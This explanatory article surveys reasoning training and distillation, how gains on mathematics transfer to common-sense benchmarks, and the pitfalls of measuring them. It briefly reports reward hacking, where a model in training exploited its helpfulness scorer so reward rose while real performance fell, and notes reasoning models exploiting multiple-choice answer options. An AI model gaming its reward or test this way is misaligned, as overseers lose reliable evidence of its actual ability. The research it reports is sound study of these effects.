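# Reasoning training and common sense: what transfers beyond mathematics and code, and why small distilled models can get worse

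## What reasoning training is and what counts as common sense

A large language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, each time calculating which word is likely to come next. Reasoning training is further training that makes the model write a long chain of thought, meaning intermediate working in ordinary language, before its final answer. Most of the practice material is mathematics and computer code, and models have improved greatly at both. It is less clear how much of this improvement carries over to common sense, the knowledge of objects, people and daily life that most adults use without noticing. It is also puzzling that some small models do worse on ordinary questions after learning to reason by copying a larger model.

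### From base model to reasoning model

A language model starts out as a base model, which is trained only to predict text, typically trillions of words from web pages and books. It absorbs a lot of information this way but makes a poor assistant. When given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Developers usually fix this in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers and learns to reproduce those answers word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which answers a request directly.

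An instruction-tuned model will also write a chain of thought if the prompt tells it to think step by step. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), this can help because the model breaks the task into smaller parts and writes down intermediate results that can inform the next step. The paper adds that each step is still a prediction of likely text, so the chain of thought can contain errors or justify an answer after the fact.

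Unlike prompting, reasoning training changes the model itself, so that it writes out long working by default. There are two main methods. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems repeatedly and receives a reward whenever a program confirms its final answer. In reasoning distillation, supervised fine-tuning trains a smaller model (the student) on chains of thought written by a stronger model (the teacher). A reasoning trace is one complete chain of thought from either model.

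### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows both methods. Newer models have overtaken it, but the company described the training in detail and released the students for anyone to download. The company started with a base model of 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and first tried reinforcement learning alone (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The model made sixteen attempts at each question. A program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and whether the working was in the right place, but not on the reasoning itself.

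The training then compared each attempt with its siblings. An attempt's advantage, the number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

advantage = (its reward − the average reward of the group) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right and earn 1, the other twelve earn 0, and all have the correct format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns most from questions it can solve some of the time.

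On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. But this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed Chinese and English in its working, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek-R1 itself came out of a longer process:

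1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable, conversational chains of thought.
2. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, plus a small reward for staying in one language.
3. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on about 800,000 samples. For the reasoning problems, the model from step 2 wrote several answers to each and the developers kept only the correct ones.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with general requests, for which other models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

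The collection in step 3 matters most for what follows, because the student models were also trained on it. In the table, a token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Domain | Samples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

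Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the samples. Since their traces are also the longest, they supply about 92% of the text. The general portion includes creative writing, role-play and open-ended questions. No category is devoted to common sense, although the general requests must involve some everyday knowledge.

DeepSeek-AI made six students, with 1.5, 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, by training existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families on this collection for two or three passes. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students started from Qwen2.5-Math models, which already specialised in mathematics, so it is harder to tell what distillation did to their common sense.

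This worked very well for teaching mathematics. The smallest student solved 83.9% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions, against 74.6% for OpenAI's far more general GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, scoring 49.9% to the student's 33.8%. Imitation also worked better than reinforcement learning for a mid-sized model. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. That helps explain why so many small reasoning models are students. DeepSeek-AI reported its students' results only on mathematics, science and code, so others had to test their common sense.

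### Why mathematics and code dominate

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a training run produces millions of attempts. A program can score mathematics by comparing the final number or formula with the known answer, and code by running it on hidden test cases. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning data because their correctness is hard to determine.

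For tasks without a checkable answer, a second model can do the scoring, but the model in training tends to exploit that scorer's weaknesses, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI saw this with its helpfulness scorer, when the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The company therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training round.

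Reasoning training can still include some common-sense practice. A program can mark a multiple-choice question about spilled milk as easily as one about chemistry, and DeepSeek-AI did train on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. It also included brain teasers among its logic problems. But a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the reward is weaker evidence that the reasoning was good. Much of everyday judgement also has no answer key. For example, some replies to a disappointed friend are better than others, but no single reply is correct.

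### What counts as common sense

Common-sense knowledge is knowledge that people rarely state because everyone already has it. *CRoW* (2023), a benchmark of common-sense reasoning in real-world tasks, gave its annotators "Lemons are sour" as an example and the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada as a counterexample, since people look that up. A common-sense task is one that most adults can do from ordinary knowledge of objects, people and language.

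Anand and colleagues describe common-sense reasoning as drawing plausible inferences about everyday situations, including physical causes, social norms, the order of events and spatial relations. Four kinds will come up repeatedly, each with an invented question here:

- Physical: Someone leaves an ice cube in a sieve over the sink on a warm evening. What is in the sieve the next morning? (Nothing.)
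- Social: Priya spends all Sunday baking a cake for Tom. Tom takes one bite, puts down his fork and calls it "interesting". How does Priya probably feel? (Hurt or disappointed.)
- Temporal: Omar opens a carton of fresh milk, puts it in the fridge and leaves for a month. Should he pour it on his cereal when he gets home? (No.)
- Everyday inference: One strip of pavement is wet, the road around it is dry, and a hose lies on the lawn beside it. What happened? (Somebody was probably watering the garden.)

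A single question can require more than one kind of common sense. Answering the milk question requires knowing how long a month is and what happens to milk. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) labelled the skills needed to answer 100 of their questions and found an average of 1.75 per question. Spatial knowledge was needed in 41% of the questions, cause and effect in 23% and social convention in 15%.

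CommonsenseQA is one of four standard tests of common sense. It has 12,247 questions with five options each. One question asks where on a river a person could fill an upright cup on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and the wrong options include a bridge and a valley. People scored 89%, and the best model of 2018 scored 56%.

Each HellaSwag problem gives the opening of an everyday scene and four possible endings. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used one language model to write wrong endings and kept those that another model could not easily distinguish from the real ones. People scored 95.6% on the resulting 70,000 problems, while the best model scored 47.3%. Anand and colleagues cite an audit that found ungrammatical options in the test. The audit also found that models often chose the same ending even when the opening was replaced with irrelevant text.

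PIQA tests physical common sense. Each question gives a practical goal and two ways of reaching it, one of which would not work. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. In "the sofa would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" refers to the sofa, but replacing "wide" with "narrow" makes "it" refer to the door. Grammar does not determine the answer, so the reader has to know something about sofas and doors. WinoGrande is a much larger successor to the Winograd Schema Challenge, which had only 150 examples.

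### Where the question came from

Doubts about reasoning and common sense are older than most reasoning models. By 2024 it was routine to prompt for a chain of thought on almost any task, on the assumption that more working would mean better answers. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT*, tested that assumption in two ways. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.)

A review of 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024 found 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a prompt for a direct answer, which gave 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from a chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

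They then ran their own experiments with 14 instruction-tuned models on 20 datasets. Average accuracy rose from 22.6% to 50.2% on mathematics, but only from 74.8% to 75.7% on common sense, which they defined as knowledge most people have rather than expertise that takes years of study. The gain on common sense varied by test. The table shows the score for each one, averaged over the 14 models. SIQA has questions about people's motives and reactions, and StrategyQA has true-or-false questions that require unstated reasoning steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

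| Test | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CommonsenseQA | 79.2% | 77.9% | −1.3 |
| SIQA | 68.2% | 66.9% | −1.3 |
| PIQA | 86.4% | 86.4% | about 0 |
| WinoGrande | 71.8% | 74.1% | +2.3 |
| StrategyQA | 68.7% | 73.0% | +4.3 |

Without StrategyQA, which was designed to need several steps, the average change on the other four is almost exactly zero. Limited room for improvement could explain part of this on PIQA, where GPT-4o already scored 95.5% without writing out any reasoning. It doesn't explain the SIQA result well, because the average model got almost a third of those questions wrong.

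Sprague and colleagues also found that as much as 95% of the improvement on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer. In a further experiment, they separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that a chain of thought helped mainly with carrying it out. This may explain why common sense gained so little. A question about a waterfall requires knowing what a waterfall is, not calculating, and writing out steps does little to supply missing knowledge.

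These results are about prompting. The paper appeared in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, and it named heavier training on chains of thought as one way forward. It was also not designed to study small models. The smallest model tested, among those with a published size, had about 7 billion parameters.

That leaves two questions. One is whether large reasoning models improve on common-sense tasks now that the long chain of thought comes from training and not just from a prompt. The other is why some small distilled models get worse at them. Answering one may not answer the other, because the two kinds of model are trained differently. A large model such as DeepSeek-R1 learns largely from its own attempts and then gets further training on general requests. Its 1.5-billion-parameter student learns to copy traces from a model more than 400 times its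 size, most of them about mathematics and code, and gets no feedback on its own attempts.

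## How a gain or loss on common sense is measured

To show that reasoning training improved or damaged a model's common sense, researchers need to compare models that differ in little besides that training. They also need a reliable way to mark the answers, enough questions to rule out luck, and a test that requires common sense.

### Choosing a comparison

The weakest design compares a reasoning model with an unrelated one. The two may differ in size, pretraining data and every later stage of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training, although it may help someone choose a model.

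A better comparison is between a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned model built from the same base model, because the two share the same size and early training. Their later training can still differ. DeepSeek-R1's training also included general requests, for example, so a change in its common sense may not come from its training on mathematics and code. It is also easy to pick a comparison model with a different base. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model started from a mathematics model, so comparing it with the general Qwen2.5 model of that size would mix the effect of distillation with that of the earlier mathematics training.

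Many newer models are hybrids, with a thinking mode that the user can switch on for a long chain of thought or off for a direct answer. Asking the same questions in both modes tests the same model with the same weights (parameters), so the difference in results measures only the effect of thinking at the time of answering. It does not measure what reasoning training did to the weights, because that training shaped the answers in both modes.

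Suppose a hybrid model scores 74% on a common-sense test with thinking on and 70% with it off, while its instruction-tuned sibling scores 75%. A study that compared only the hybrid's two modes would report a 4-point gain from thinking, but the hybrid with thinking on still scores a point lower than its sibling.

Switching thinking off also does not turn a hybrid back into an ordinary instruction-tuned model. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics: one on long reasoning traces, one on short direct solutions and one on a mixture. With thinking off, the mixed copy solved 77.4% of MATH-500, against 53.1% for the copy trained only on direct solutions. The mixed copy's supposedly direct answers were about seven times as long and often contained words such as "wait".

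Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, found a similar leak in hybrids that were trained further only with thinking off. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between the two modes, then cancelled the shift towards thinking caused by the training. They estimate that 42% to 79% of the improvement depended on thinking behaviour the model already had. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) recommends asking separately whether training added a capability and whether it changed the model's access to an existing one. The measurements come from mathematics and science questions, so the size of the leak on common-sense questions is unknown.

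The strongest design trains two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with reasoning traces and the other with direct answers. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had a single teacher model write both versions by switching its thinking mode. The traces were still 5 to 20 times as long as the direct answers, so the reasoning student trained on far more text. The researchers also tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment, separately for the two kinds of student. Because this design compares the students with each other, researchers also need the original model's score under the same conditions to show that a small model became worse than it was before.

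### Marking the answers

One way to mark a multiple-choice question does not require the model to write anything. A program attaches each option to the question in turn and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the option. It then picks the option with the highest average log-probability:

score of an option = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens in the option, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. This method suits base models and very small models, which often fail to follow an answer format. But it does not let the model write a chain of thought, so it cannot measure a reasoning model as people use it. It can also favour an option because of its length. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* that a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72% on HellaSwag questions where the right ending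 was the longest and 59% on the rest.

Their figures also show that, when scored by probabilities, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student got 42% on HellaSwag, while the Qwen2.5 model of the same size got 66%. Distillation may account for only part of this gap, because the student could not reason before answering and had started from a mathematics model.

The other way is to let the model write a response and then extract its answer, usually with a program that searches for a phrase such as "the answer is B". If the model writes "the sieve will be empty" instead of giving the letter, the program may mark a correct answer wrong.

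In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied five such search rules to answers from five reasoning models on MMLU. Qwen3-8B scored highest under one rule, and Qwen3-14B scored highest under a more flexible version of it. The researchers then gave each model its own reasoning and asked it to state its answer again. Qwen3-32B now came first with 87.1%, 5 points above its best score under any rule. The largest average change that Sprague and colleagues found on a common-sense test was smaller, at 4.3 points.

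Unreadable answers can be most common with small models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the program could not read 97.6% of the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM's answers on a test of grade-school science, but it could read nearly all of the 9-billion version's answers. Reasoning models can have the same problem. In *ABCD* (2026), most models used the requested wording in over 95% of their answers, but two DeepSeek models used it in only about 70–80%. Back-up rules recovered nearly all the answers that didn't use the wording, which a stricter program would have marked wrong.

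Another language model can act as the judge instead. Boizard and colleagues used three judges and took the majority verdict. Each judge ignored the working and checked whether the final answer meant the same as the reference answer. The judges' scores differed by less than 2 points on every test, but judges can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias. Everyday questions are also harder to judge than mathematics, because an acceptable answer may look nothing like the reference answer.

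### Multiple choice and open answers

A list of options can help a model that could not have produced the answer on its own. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 models questions with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models.

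Lucky guesses explain some of this. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest should score 60 + 40 ÷ 4 = 70%. If it scores 85%, the other 15 points come from using the options in some way. Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models generally gained more of these extra points.

They also showed the models only the answer options, without the questions. PIQA and HellaSwag were among the easiest tests to guess this way. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, where random guessing gives 50%.

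A model that picks the right option without seeing the question is not always cheating. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the reasoning of models that saw only the options. Some used shallow tricks, such as picking the odd one out, but others recalled relevant facts or tried to reconstruct the missing question, which may itself take common sense. Reasoning improved accuracy without the question in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test. A gain on a multiple-choice test may therefore be partly a gain in test-taking, and asking the same questions without answer options is a useful check.

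### The token limit

Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may write, mainly to control cost. Long chains of thought sometimes reach this limit, though direct answers rarely do. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Jo and colleagues found that 2.8% to 6.8% of reasoning models' outputs were cut off before the model finished thinking, mostly because it had begun to repeat itself.

Suppose a reasoning model attempts 100 questions, finishes 80 answers and gets 64 of those right. It scores 64 ÷ 100 = 64% if unfinished answers count as wrong, and 64 ÷ 80 = 80% if the evaluator excludes them. The two figures answer different questions:

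- 64% is how often a user would get a correct answer within this limit.
- 80% is how often an answer is correct, given that the model finishes it.

If the model's instruction-tuned counterpart finishes every answer and scores 72%, the reasoning model is 8 points worse when unfinished answers count as wrong and 8 points better when they are excluded. Without a limit, the reasoning model could score anywhere from 64% to 84%. Excluding unfinished answers probably overstates its accuracy, since hard questions tend to take longer. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones.

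Researchers follow different rules for answers that are cut off or can't be extracted. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped an average of 17% of responses because a program could not extract the answer or the model's stated confidence, and reasoning models often hit the token limit. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, also excluded cut-off answers, and one model's perfect score on their longest logic chains is based on only 3 of 20 trials.

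*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excluded unreadable answers because the models were at fault: they contradicted themselves, buried the answer or repeated a character endlessly. It seems better to count such answers as wrong for that same reason, since a user could not have used them either. The choice made little difference in this paper because only 1.3% of the answers in a checked sample were unreadable.

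### Sampling error and the size of a gain

A test is a sample of all the questions that its authors could have asked, so part of any score is luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of that luck, for a score p on n questions:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 75% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100) = 0.043, or 4.3 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 66.5% to 83.5%. On HellaSwag's 10,042 public validation questions, the same score would have a standard error of 0.4 points.

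The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score. If both score around 75% on separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is 6.1 points, so a gap of less than about 12 points could easily be due to chance. Giving both models the same questions reduces this error, because they tend to get the same ones wrong. Miller therefore recommends comparing them question by question. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error falls to 4.3 points and the threshold to about 8.5.

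The usual interval is also too narrow on small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For three correct answers out of three, the usual formula gives an error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%.

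Models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run can give different answers. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, for example, gives averages over five runs on a test of everyday trick questions. But repeated runs do not add new questions, so they remove only part of the error. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, five runs would cut the standard error by about a third, and no number of runs would halve it. Repeated runs also cannot show whether a second training run would have produced an equally good model.

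A gain can be absolute, measured in points, or relative, measured as a percentage of the starting score. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Zero rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, an absolute gain of 62.3 points and a relative gain of 399%. A model that starts at 86.4% on PIQA can gain at most 13.6 points, or 16%. Relative gains therefore make progress look larger where the starting score was low. This affects the Transferability Index, which divides a model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain on mathematics.

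### The quality of the tests

Chizhov and colleagues had a language model check all of HellaSwag's public validation questions for faults, and people checked a sample of its judgments. The model found grammar or spelling errors in the wrong endings of 68.6% of the questions, and utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1%, such as a recommendation for car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". It also flagged 8.0% of the questions as having more than one correct ending and 1.1% as having the wrong ending marked as correct.

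When the researchers removed the opening of the scene, models still chose the same ending 68% of the time on average. All ten tested models answered 18% of the questions correctly without it. The researchers then ran a similar check on other tests with one 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3:

| Test | Random guessing | Full question | Options only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
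| PIQA | 50% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 58.9% | 49.8% |

WinoGrande was the only benchmark where models needed the question to choose an answer. Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag scores are still somewhat informative, but a change of a few points could reflect a model's sensitivity to clumsy writing instead of its common sense.

Faulty questions matter more as scores approach 100%. If 8% of questions have two correct endings and 1% have the wrong answer marked, a person with perfect common sense would score about 95%. Differences between models above that level may have little to do with common sense. A strong model has almost no room to improve on an easy test, so a flat score there is weak evidence that reasoning training failed to help.

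The standard tests have been public for years, so their questions may have leaked into the training data. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that leaks explain their HellaSwag results, partly because models also chose the same wrong answers without the opening text. A leak could still distort comparisons before and after training. If a base model had memorised some answers and its student forgot them, the student would appear to have lost common sense.

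Human scores need the same scrutiny. SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7% is the average score of nine people who, according to Epoch AI, took only some of its 213 questions. If one of them had scored 20 points lower, the average would have fallen by about 2 points. The nine may also not be typical of adults in general.

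## What training on mathematics carries over to other tasks

Mathematics supplies most of the practice in reasoning training, so one useful experiment is to train a model on mathematics alone and see what happens to its other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model, after auditing more than 20 open reasoning models. They used twelve tests in three groups:

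- Mathematics: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.
- "Other reasoning": graduate science (GPQA Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and professional health-care exams (HeadQA).
- "Non-reasoning": questions about a passage in the course of a conversation (CoQA), following precise instructions (IFEval), telling facts from fabrications (HaluEval) and common sense about time (MC-TACO).

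MC-TACO is the only common-sense test among the twelve. It covers how long everyday events last, how often they happen and in what order. For example, a holiday usually takes longer than a walk.

### The audit of released models

Huan and colleagues compared each reasoning model with the model it started from. They give full results for nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers and six trained by reinforcement learning. By their summary measure, all nine supervised fine-tuning models got worse on the non-reasoning tests, and five of the six reinforcement-learning models got better.

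The results for reinforcement learning are less favourable on MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time. Reinforcement learning rarely raised scores, though it usually did little harm. Of the six models trained this way, one gained 2.2 points, four lost between 0.5 and 3.8, and General-Reasoner lost 16.5. The nine imitators lost between 2.3 and 40.7 points.

General-Reasoner also provides the audit's closest comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning. The researchers trained an imitation version from the same base model, on 232,000 questions from the General-Reasoner project that cover subjects such as chemistry and business as well as mathematics. The two versions did about equally badly on MC-TACO, scoring 49.4% with imitation and 51.2% with reinforcement learning, compared with 67.7% for the base model. Most other models in the audit differ in training data, size or starting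 point, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the method.

### The controlled study

Researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, making sixteen attempts per problem. The other two imitated only correct answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger model with a thinking mode. The thinking-trace student imitated answers written with thinking on, and the short-answer student imitated answers written with thinking off.

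| Test (score in %) | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Thinking-trace student | Short-answer student |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, average of four | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Other reasoning, average of four | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |

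On MC-TACO, the reinforcement-learning model gained 6.3 points, the thinking-trace student lost 29.5, and the short-answer student lost 1.6. The first two, which both learned long reasoning, improved by similar amounts on mathematics, so they do not differ on MC-TACO because one learned much less than the other.

The averages for other reasoning in this table are calculated from the individual scores. The paper prints an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model, but the model's four scores average 51.0. Using 51.0 reduces its lead over the thinking-trace student from 14.7 points to 5.7, and most of that remaining lead comes from programming. The thinking-trace student did slightly better on planning.

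### How much of the loss is lost common sense

Two MC-TACO scores, which add up to 100%, recur in the audit. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student and OpenThinker3-7B, another imitator, both scored 33.9%. The short-answer student scored 66.1%, as did Qwen3-14B (with thinking on), the finished product built on the same base model.

This would happen if some models gave the same verdict every time. MC-TACO pairs each question with proposed answers, and a model can judge each one plausible or implausible. If 66.1% of the proposed answers are implausible, a model that rejects everything scores 66.1% and a model that accepts everything scores 33.9%. The short-answer student may therefore have shown no common sense about time, and the base model's 67.7% is barely better than the score for rejecting everything. The thinking-trace student's fall to 38.2% could be mostly a switch from rejecting answers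 to accepting them. This is an inference, because Huan and colleagues do not report how often each model gave each verdict. The reinforcement-learning model's 74.0% is more impressive in this light, because a model could not reach it by giving the same verdict every time.

MC-TACO is also the only one of the twelve tests for which the paper gives no text-generation settings, so the researchers probably scored it by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options. That method would have prevented the thinking-trace student from generating a trace before it answered.

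The losses on the other three non-reasoning tests need similar caution, because Qwen3-14B shows much the same pattern when a user merely turns thinking on:

| Test (score in %) | Qwen3-14B, thinking off | Qwen3-14B, thinking on | Thinking-trace student |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CoQA | 44.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| IFEval | 90.5 | 42.9 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | 70.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

The first two columns show the same model with the same weights, so forgetting cannot explain the difference between them. More likely, the marking program treated the thinking text as part of the answer, or the model failed to finish. The thinking-trace student's scores are similar, so much of its apparent forgetting may have the same cause. This does not explain why the short-answer student also did badly on all three tests, since it learned from answers without a thinking phase.

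### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in one number per group of tests. They average the relative gains (changes as a share of the starting score) within each group, and divide by the average for mathematics:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on the group ÷ average relative gain on mathematics)

A positive index means that the group improved along with mathematics, and a negative one means that it got worse. The calculation for the non-reasoning group is:

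| | Reinforcement learning | Thinking-trace student |
|---|---:|---:|
| CoQA | +182.00% | −83.00% |
| MC-TACO | +9.31% | −43.57% |
| IFEval | +1.16% | −38.87% |
| HaluEval | +14.01% | −93.56% |
| Average of the four | +51.62% | −64.75% |
| Average on mathematics | +175.89% | +157.05% |
| Transferability Index | +29.3 | −41.2 |

About 88% of the reinforcement-learning model's gain comes from CoQA, because the score there almost tripled, from the base model's low 10.0% to 28.2%. Without CoQA, the index would be +4.6. The MC-TACO gain, which matters most for common sense, contributes less than 5% of the total.

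The problem is worse for weaker models. The highest non-reasoning index in the audit, +104.5, belongs to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3% to 1.3% and its HaluEval score from 1.1% to 2.1%, while its MC-TACO and IFEval scores both fell. Neither AIME test can count toward this model's index, because the base model scored zero on both.

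Dividing by the gain on mathematics distorts the index in a different way. The short-answer student's non-reasoning scores fell by 45% on average, less than the thinking-trace student's 65%. But the short-answer student's index is −250.2, six times as bad as the other student's, because its mathematics scores improved so little.

For other reasoning tasks, the paper reports +68.6 for the thinking-trace student and +79.6 for reinforcement learning. Recalculating from the formula and the individual scores gives about +86 and +84, which puts the student slightly ahead. Planning dominates both figures because the base model scored only 10.7% on it. The separate test scores are a better guide than the index.

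### Drift from the original model

Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation does harm because it moves a model too far from its original state. They measured this movement inside the model and in its output.

Each layer of a model represents a token as a long list of numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary most. The researchers gave the original and trained models the same questions. They located each layer's average list along the two main directions, averaged these positions over the layers, and measured the distance between the models' resulting points.

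| Distance moved | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| Thinking-trace student | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Short-answer student | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

Drift in the output is a change in the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. KL divergence is a standard way to compare two such sets of probabilities:

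KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to token x, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. If the original model gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, and the trained model gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.22. On IFEval, the reinforcement-learning model diverged from the base model by 0.019 and the short-answer student by 0.283.

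In one example of drift, the researchers asked each model for a resignation email and told it to repeat the request first. The model trained with reinforcement learning repeated the request and then wrote the email. The student trained on thinking traces discussed the instruction at length and got stuck in a loop for more than 3,000 tokens.

The students that drifted furthest internally did not always lose the most, which they should have if drift caused the losses. On the non-reasoning tests, the short-answer student moved about three times as far as the thinking-trace student but lost less. The thinking-trace student moved hardly any further than the reinforcement-learning model, yet it averaged 21.1% and the reinforcement-learning model averaged 53.2%. The audit has similar cases, such as LIMO-32B and s1.1-32B, two students that started from the same model. Both moved 7.5 on these tests,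 but LIMO lost 3.2 points on IFEval and s1.1 lost 26.3. The distance measures how much a model's activity changed, which may have little to do with whether the change was harmful.

The output measurements fit the advantage of reinforcement learning better, and other studies offer a reason. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text that the model itself wrote, called on-policy data. This makes some of the model's existing answers more likely, whereas imitation makes the teacher's text more likely, even when it is unnatural for the student. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting mainly to on-policy data, and less to the method of calculating advantages or the penalty for moving away from the original model. Huan and colleagues had switched that penalty off, so it cannot explain their result. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning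 Improve General LLM Capabilities?* also names on-policy training as the key mechanism, even when the training signal comes from supervised learning.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the original, measured on the newly trained task. On mathematics, the training task in the controlled study, the reinforcement-learning model diverged by 0.084 and the short-answer student by 0.372. This can explain why common sense survives training on mathematics, but not why the MC-TACO score rose.

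### When imitation does less harm

In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result for imitation. They tested LIMO and s1.1, two models fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. LIMO learned from 817 long mathematics traces, and s1.1 from 1,000 long traces, mostly about mathematics. They also had GPT-4o shorten the s1.1 answers and trained another student on the shortened versions.

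| Test (score in %) | Original | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1 with short answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LogiQA (logic) | 65.4 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 26.4 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 50.0 | 55.1 | 60.6 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 93.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 80.6 |
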